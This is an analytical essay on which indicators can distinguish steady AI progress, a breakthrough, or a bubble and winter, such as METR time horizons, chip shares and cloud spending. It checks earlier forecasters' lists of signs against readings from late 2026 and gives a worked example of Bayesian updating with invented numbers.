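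People often follow the indicators that suit their opinion. Hanania writes in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* that people who see AI as a normal technology, including Hanania, prefer market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or the end of the world listen to people in the industry. In November 2026 chip shares fell while models improved, so both groups found evidence for their views.

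### Why famous signals settle so little

A steep fall in AI shares could happen on all three paths. On the steady-disruption path, investors may sell because cheap rivals are taking the leaders' profits. On the bubble-and-winter path, they may sell because they no longer expect data centres to be profitable. On the breakthrough path, they may sell because interest rates have risen, because voters have blocked construction, or because a better method seems to need fewer chips. A fall is probably most likely on the bubble-and-winter path, so it is weak evidence for that path.

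Share prices also move far more in a day than the prospects of AI can change. The Philadelphia semiconductor index topped 10,000 on 3 December and lost 6.4% the next day (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%*). It had fallen 6.7% on 22 October (EconoTimes, 2026, *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts*), the same month that Meta raised the lower end of its spending guidance.

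Rising capital expenditure fits a bubble as well as a breakthrough, even though it looks like good news. O'Reilly points out that companies borrowing hundreds of billions for data centres are being prudent if AI is about to transform the economy. If AI spreads slowly, the same spending resembles the fibre-optic overbuilding of 1999. A large fall in spending would be much more informative, because only the bubble-and-winter path predicts it.

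Another cheap Chinese model would also be weak evidence. We would expect such models regularly under steady disruption, but followers can also copy leaders who are speeding up, and during a crash they can still release models they have already trained.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. The doubling counts against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would prevent any large gain from extra AI labour. But the shortage could still appear at a higher pace. Automation would then come early, and the acceleration would soon fade.

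### Nine indicators and their latest readings

The thresholds below for doubling time, margins and capital expenditure come from the definitions of the three paths. The other entries are rough expectations.

| Indicator | Steady disruption | Breakthrough | Bubble and winter | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 1.8 to 7.2 months | Below 1.8 months | Above 7.2 months | 3.6 months (November 2026) |
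| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | About 3-fold | Rising from year to year | Falling towards 2-fold or less | 2.5-fold from Kimi K2 to K3 (July 2026) |
| Lag of open-weight models | Constant or shrinking | Growing | Shrinking, because leaders slow down | 4 months on average (January–May 2026) |
| Leaders' prices and margins | Price cuts, adjusted margins below 15% | Best models keep their price, margins of 15% or more | Price cuts, falling revenue | OpenAI cutting prices; Anthropic's margin about 15% |
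| Use of installed chips | Mostly full | Full, with customers waiting | Many idle | Microsoft short of capacity (October 2026) |
| Token use after price cuts | Grows about as fast as prices fall | Grows faster than prices fall | Grows more slowly than prices fall | No visible rise in total use on OpenRouter (August 2026) |
| Extra interest that AI borrowers pay | High for weak companies | Low for most companies | High even for strong companies | High for weak companies (November 2026) |
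| Cloud companies' capital expenditure | At least half the 2026 level | At or above the 2026 level | Below half the 2026 level | About $730 billion in 2026; $935 billion projected for 2027 |
| AI's share of AI research | Rises slowly | Approaches the whole | Levels off | 26% at Anthropic (August 2026) |

Only the doubling time has a different range for each path. Busy chips and rising capital expenditure fit both steady disruption and a breakthrough, so chip use and spending are mainly useful as a warning of a winter if they fall. A short lag between leaders and followers fits both steady disruption and a winter, because followers can catch up by speeding up or because the leaders have slowed, so the lag has to be read together with the leaders' pace.

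Even the doubling time depends on the period it covers. By two estimates, the pace did not change during 2026. *METR Time Horizons* calculated earlier in the year that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, which is one doubling every 3.6 months, and Kinniment and colleagues later estimated the same doubling time. Their estimate suggests acceleration if it is compared with METR's earlier figure of 4.3 months.

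Epoch AI also found a steady pace, with the best score on its Capabilities Index rising in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, the same as METR's older estimate.

A breakthrough might not show up in these figures at first. Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. He thinks the acceleration is clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included. If companies hold back their best models for longer, outsiders will see any breakthrough later.

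The share of AI research done by AI ought to be the best early sign of a breakthrough, but outsiders can hardly check it. According to METR, even people who saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted found that much of it had several plausible interpretations. OpenAI publishes more. It reported that in October a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of agents a day at list prices, about twice as much as in September. That figure measures how much AI the researchers use, and it could rise quickly without any extra discoveries.

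METR's "expenditure horizon" comes closer to measuring results. It is the budget at which people and an AI agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and people are cheaper above it. In the NanoGPT contest, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, according to The Decoder. Repeating the measurement with the newest models would be useful.

The cause of the acceleration matters as well as its size. Naam mentions an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. If they are right, a fall in investment would remove much of the acceleration. If AI's own work is the main cause, more of it would survive a crash.

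The average lag of open-weight models has grown slightly, from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. The lag in visual reasoning was about seven months in September, as measured by Epoch AI's test of whether models understand photographs of furniture assembly. The breakthrough path predicts a growing lag, but better defences against distillation would also produce one.

Evidence on chip use comes mostly from companies that sell computing and from outside estimates. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. For borrowing, the useful number is how far AI companies' interest rates exceed the government's, because the government's rate affects every borrower.

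The biggest gap in the data is the followers' share of customers' spending, which the definition of steady disruption depends on. The clearest figure is from mid-2025, when closed models took 96% of revenue on OpenRouter. Followers could have doubled or tripled their share since then without changing any reading in the table.

### Two lists of signs, checked in December 2026

In early 2025, Steve Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* set out a slow and a fast scenario and listed signs that would distinguish them. He defined AGI as AI that can replace people cost-effectively in more than 95% of economic activity. In the fast scenario, he expected major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all in 2026. O'Reilly's list for 2026 contrasts an "economic singularity", in which AI transforms most work within the decade, with AI as a normal technology.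 It also includes signs of a bubble.

| Sign | List | What it was meant to indicate | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A larger model brings broad advances, preferably by the end of 2025 | Newman | Fast progress | Happened by April 2026 |
| Capital expenditure keeps growing geometrically | Newman | Fast progress | Happened in 2025 and 2026 |
| People give agents longer and longer real tasks | Newman | Fast progress | Happening inside AI companies |
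| Reasoning improves where answers are not simply right or wrong | Newman | Fast progress | Partly |
| AI becomes hard to trick | Newman | Fast progress | Not yet |
| At least one new kind of method a year | Newman | Fast progress | Unclear |
| Anthropic sells shares to the public before OpenAI | O'Reilly | Normal technology | Happened |
| Demand meets or exceeds capacity for several years | O'Reilly | Economic singularity | True so far |
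| Suppliers keep financing their customers | O'Reilly | Bubble | Happening |
| Companies' AI projects stall at the trial stage | O'Reilly | Bubble | Mostly not |

The larger model was Mythos, which came a few months after Newman's preferred date. Capital expenditure grew by about 70% in 2025 and again in 2026. Growth is projected to slow to 28% in 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet*.

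In Newman's slow scenario, agents mostly disappoint, and models have particular trouble with tasks of more than a few hours. METR's 27-hour result contradicts this for tasks with checkable answers. The scenario is less clearly wrong about real work, since OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of research tasks that take people four to eight hours.

Another part of Newman's slow scenario is still plausible, which is that gains might stay limited to problems with clear answers. He expected this to limit AI's effect on productivity. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not find any evaluation designed by a model useful, but they rated recent models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models seem to be improving at tasks that need judgment. Trends in such tasks would separate Newman's scenarios better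 than another mathematics score, but Matt Putz of METR expects them to remain difficult to establish.

A twofold speedup fits Newman's slow scenario as well as the fast one, although many people took METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled as a sign of an approaching intelligence explosion. In the slow scenario, AI also speeds up the people looking for new ideas "by only a factor of two". Newman was describing the years up to 2035, however, so a doubling by 2026 makes that scenario look too slow. A rise to three or four times in 2027 would fit only the fast scenario, while several years at two would favour the slow one.

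Newman also thought that AGI within three or four years would need about one breakthrough a year as important as reasoning models, and probably one that let AI keep learning from experience. *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), appliedAI Institute's guide for European decision-makers, reported in August that several new designs were under development, some aimed at continual learning, but none was in commercial use. Either fast progress doesn't need a breakthrough in continual learning, or the lack of one will slow AI down later.

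O'Reilly thought Anthropic would probably go public first and called this "a very strong normal technology signal", because it suggested a company pursuing ordinary profits. Anthropic did go first, but it was also the company where METR found AI research speeding up. A developer that expected an intelligence explosion would also have good reason to sell shares, to pay for the enormous amount of computing it would need. Going public is therefore a poor way to tell the scenarios apart, even though O'Reilly's prediction was correct.

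Two of O'Reilly's other signs are both present, though they point in opposite directions. Customers want more computing than the cloud companies can supply, which O'Reilly took as a sign of an economic singularity, and Nvidia is still financing its customers, which O'Reilly took as a sign of a bubble. The two are compatible if the technology is valuable and some of the companies building it have borrowed too much.

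Company projects have stalled less than O'Reilly feared. appliedAI Institute cites a Deloitte survey in which 67% of companies had moved at least one agent project from a trial into regular use, up from 23% in 2024. It also cites a security analysis that found exploitable weaknesses in 26% of installations of OpenClaw, an agent that controls a user's computer. Newman and O'Reilly both saw agents' poor resistance to tricks as an obstacle to adoption, but so far adoption has grown even though the problem remains unsolved.

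O'Reilly's boldest guess was that the bubble would burst when the success of Anthropic and Google persuaded investors that OpenAI could not pay for the data centres it had ordered. Something similar happened on a small scale on 4 December, when investors sold chip shares after learning that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* explains that a large buyer of computing with flat sales may not be able to keep its commitments. JM Financial had already called OpenAI's smaller and cheaper November funding round the first sign that outside investors might stop funding weaker customers. O'Reilly may have identified the right weak point, but investment has not collapsed.

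appliedAI Institute has a list of its own, with thresholds, and gives a plateau a 5% chance over 36 months, continued progress 50% and accelerated progress 45%. One of its signs of a plateau is that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, stay below 50%. The best score it reports is already 84.6%. AI could stop improving tomorrow without ever meeting that condition, so a test for a plateau should use the rate of improvement instead of a fixed score.

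Readings also go out of date quickly. The list gives the four largest cloud companies' 2026 spending as more than $600 billion in one place and more than $350 billion in another.

### A worked example of updating

The following numbers are invented to show the method. They cover only the pace of capability over the next two years, which can be faster, unchanged or stalled. Each outcome starts with a probability of one third. Then chip shares fall by 40%, and researchers report a shorter doubling time for the time horizon.

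| | Faster | Unchanged | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Assumed chance of the fall in shares | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Probability after the fall | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Assumed chance of the shorter doubling time | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Probability after both | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

Each number in the third row is the starting probability times the chance below it, divided by the sum of the three products. For faster progress this gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.30 + 0.50) = 0.24. The last row repeats the calculation with the third row as the starting probabilities. Rounding makes some rows add up to 1.01.

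Only the ratios between the assumed chances matter. The fall in shares halves the odds of faster progress relative to stalled progress, because its assumed chance is 0.25 under faster progress and 0.50 under stalled progress. The shorter doubling time multiplies those odds by 12, because its assumed chances are 0.60 and 0.05. Together, the two observations raise the odds sixfold, although the fall in shares would probably get more attention.

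The result is sensitive to several of these choices:

| Change to the example | Faster | Unchanged | Stalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| The fall in shares is equally likely at every pace | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| The shorter doubling time has a chance of 0.10 if progress stalls | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| The shorter doubling time has chances of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
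| The starting probabilities are appliedAI Institute's | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| The shorter doubling time counts twice | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The assumptions in the fourth row are at least as defensible as those in the original example. METR's estimated doubling time could have become shorter because the estimate covers a different period, even if the pace hasn't changed recently. A short doubling time in 2026 is also compatible with a stall in 2028 if investors withdraw in between. Under these weaker assumptions, the two pieces of news almost cancel out, and all three probabilities are close to one third.

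The calculation also treats the two signals as independent at any given pace of progress. That is doubtful, because fast progress can itself make chip shares fall. The drop on 14 September, for example, followed calls from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development, which they would have had less reason to make if models had stopped improving. If a shorter doubling time raises the chance of the fall in shares under faster progress from 0.25 to 0.40, the final probability of faster progress rises from 0.64 to 0.74.

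Counting the same evidence twice is a more common mistake. METR's doubling time and its estimate of Anthropic's pace partly describe the same models. Someone who treated them as independent signals, each with the chances in the original example, would go from 64% to 87% confident of faster progress, and most of that increase would come from the overlap.

### Dates to watch

The next scheduled events will move share prices but do little to distinguish the paths. The Federal Reserve meets on 9 and 10 December and may raise interest rates again, and the trade truce between the United States and China runs until 10 January, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*. Higher rates would hurt AI companies that need to borrow, whether or not their models were improving.

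| Date | Event or forecast | Informative result |
|---|---|---|
| Late January 2027 | Cloud companies announce their spending plans for 2027 | Plans below the 2026 total |
| Early 2027 | Anthropic reports its fourth quarter | Adjusted margin clearly above or below 15% |
| January–June 2027 | On one fitted trend, Chinese models match Claude Mythos Preview | A match well before or after this period |
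| November 2027 | One year after METR's latest update | Time horizon far from 270 hours |
| End of 2027 | Two forecasts of AI's pace fall due | A clear speed-up or slowdown |

The January spending plans are the most important financial test in the next few months. Analysts already expect about $935 billion, so we would learn little from a figure close to that. Plans below 2026's $730 billion would be a surprise on the breakthrough path, but they would not establish a collapse, which would require spending to fall below about $365 billion. Still, the companies have already signed many of their contracts, so even a modest cut for 2027 could be the first part of a larger one.

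Anthropic's results would be more useful alongside news of where its customers went. A fall in its margin would be good evidence of steady disruption if the companies following it gained revenue, but would mean almost the opposite if Anthropic had again paid extra for scarce computing.

For the time horizon, a year is about the shortest useful wait. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon would reach these lengths:

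| Doubling time | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 3.6 months | 86 hours | 270 hours |
| 7.2 months | 48 hours | 86 hours |

ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in the human task times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The error would matter little if it affected every reading equally, but it would not cancel out if METR changed its tasks again between readings. By May, a stall would leave the horizon 1.8 times shorter than the trend predicts, a gap that an error of that size could hide. By November, the gap would be more than threefold, and a breakthrough would put the horizon at ten times the trend. To measure a horizon that long, METR would need tasks that take people more than a year of full-time work.

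Some alarming predictions also have dates, but their failure would not always be informative. Mother Jones reported that Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking personally, said in November there was "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or the government would be overthrown. If he meant a 10% chance, reaching the end of May without either event would reduce the odds that he was right by only about a tenth.

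The forecasts for 2027 differ more sharply. *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, now expects the intelligence explosion to happen that year. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that growth in the time horizon will slow down in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning is that reinforcement learning began with a small share of developers' computing and so could grow much faster than the total, but once its share is large, it can grow only as fast as the total. There was no sign of this slowdown by November 2026. If the doubling time is still 3.6 months or shorter at the end of 2027, the slowdown prediction will have failed, and if it is well above 3.6 months, Kokotajlo will almost certainly have been wrong.
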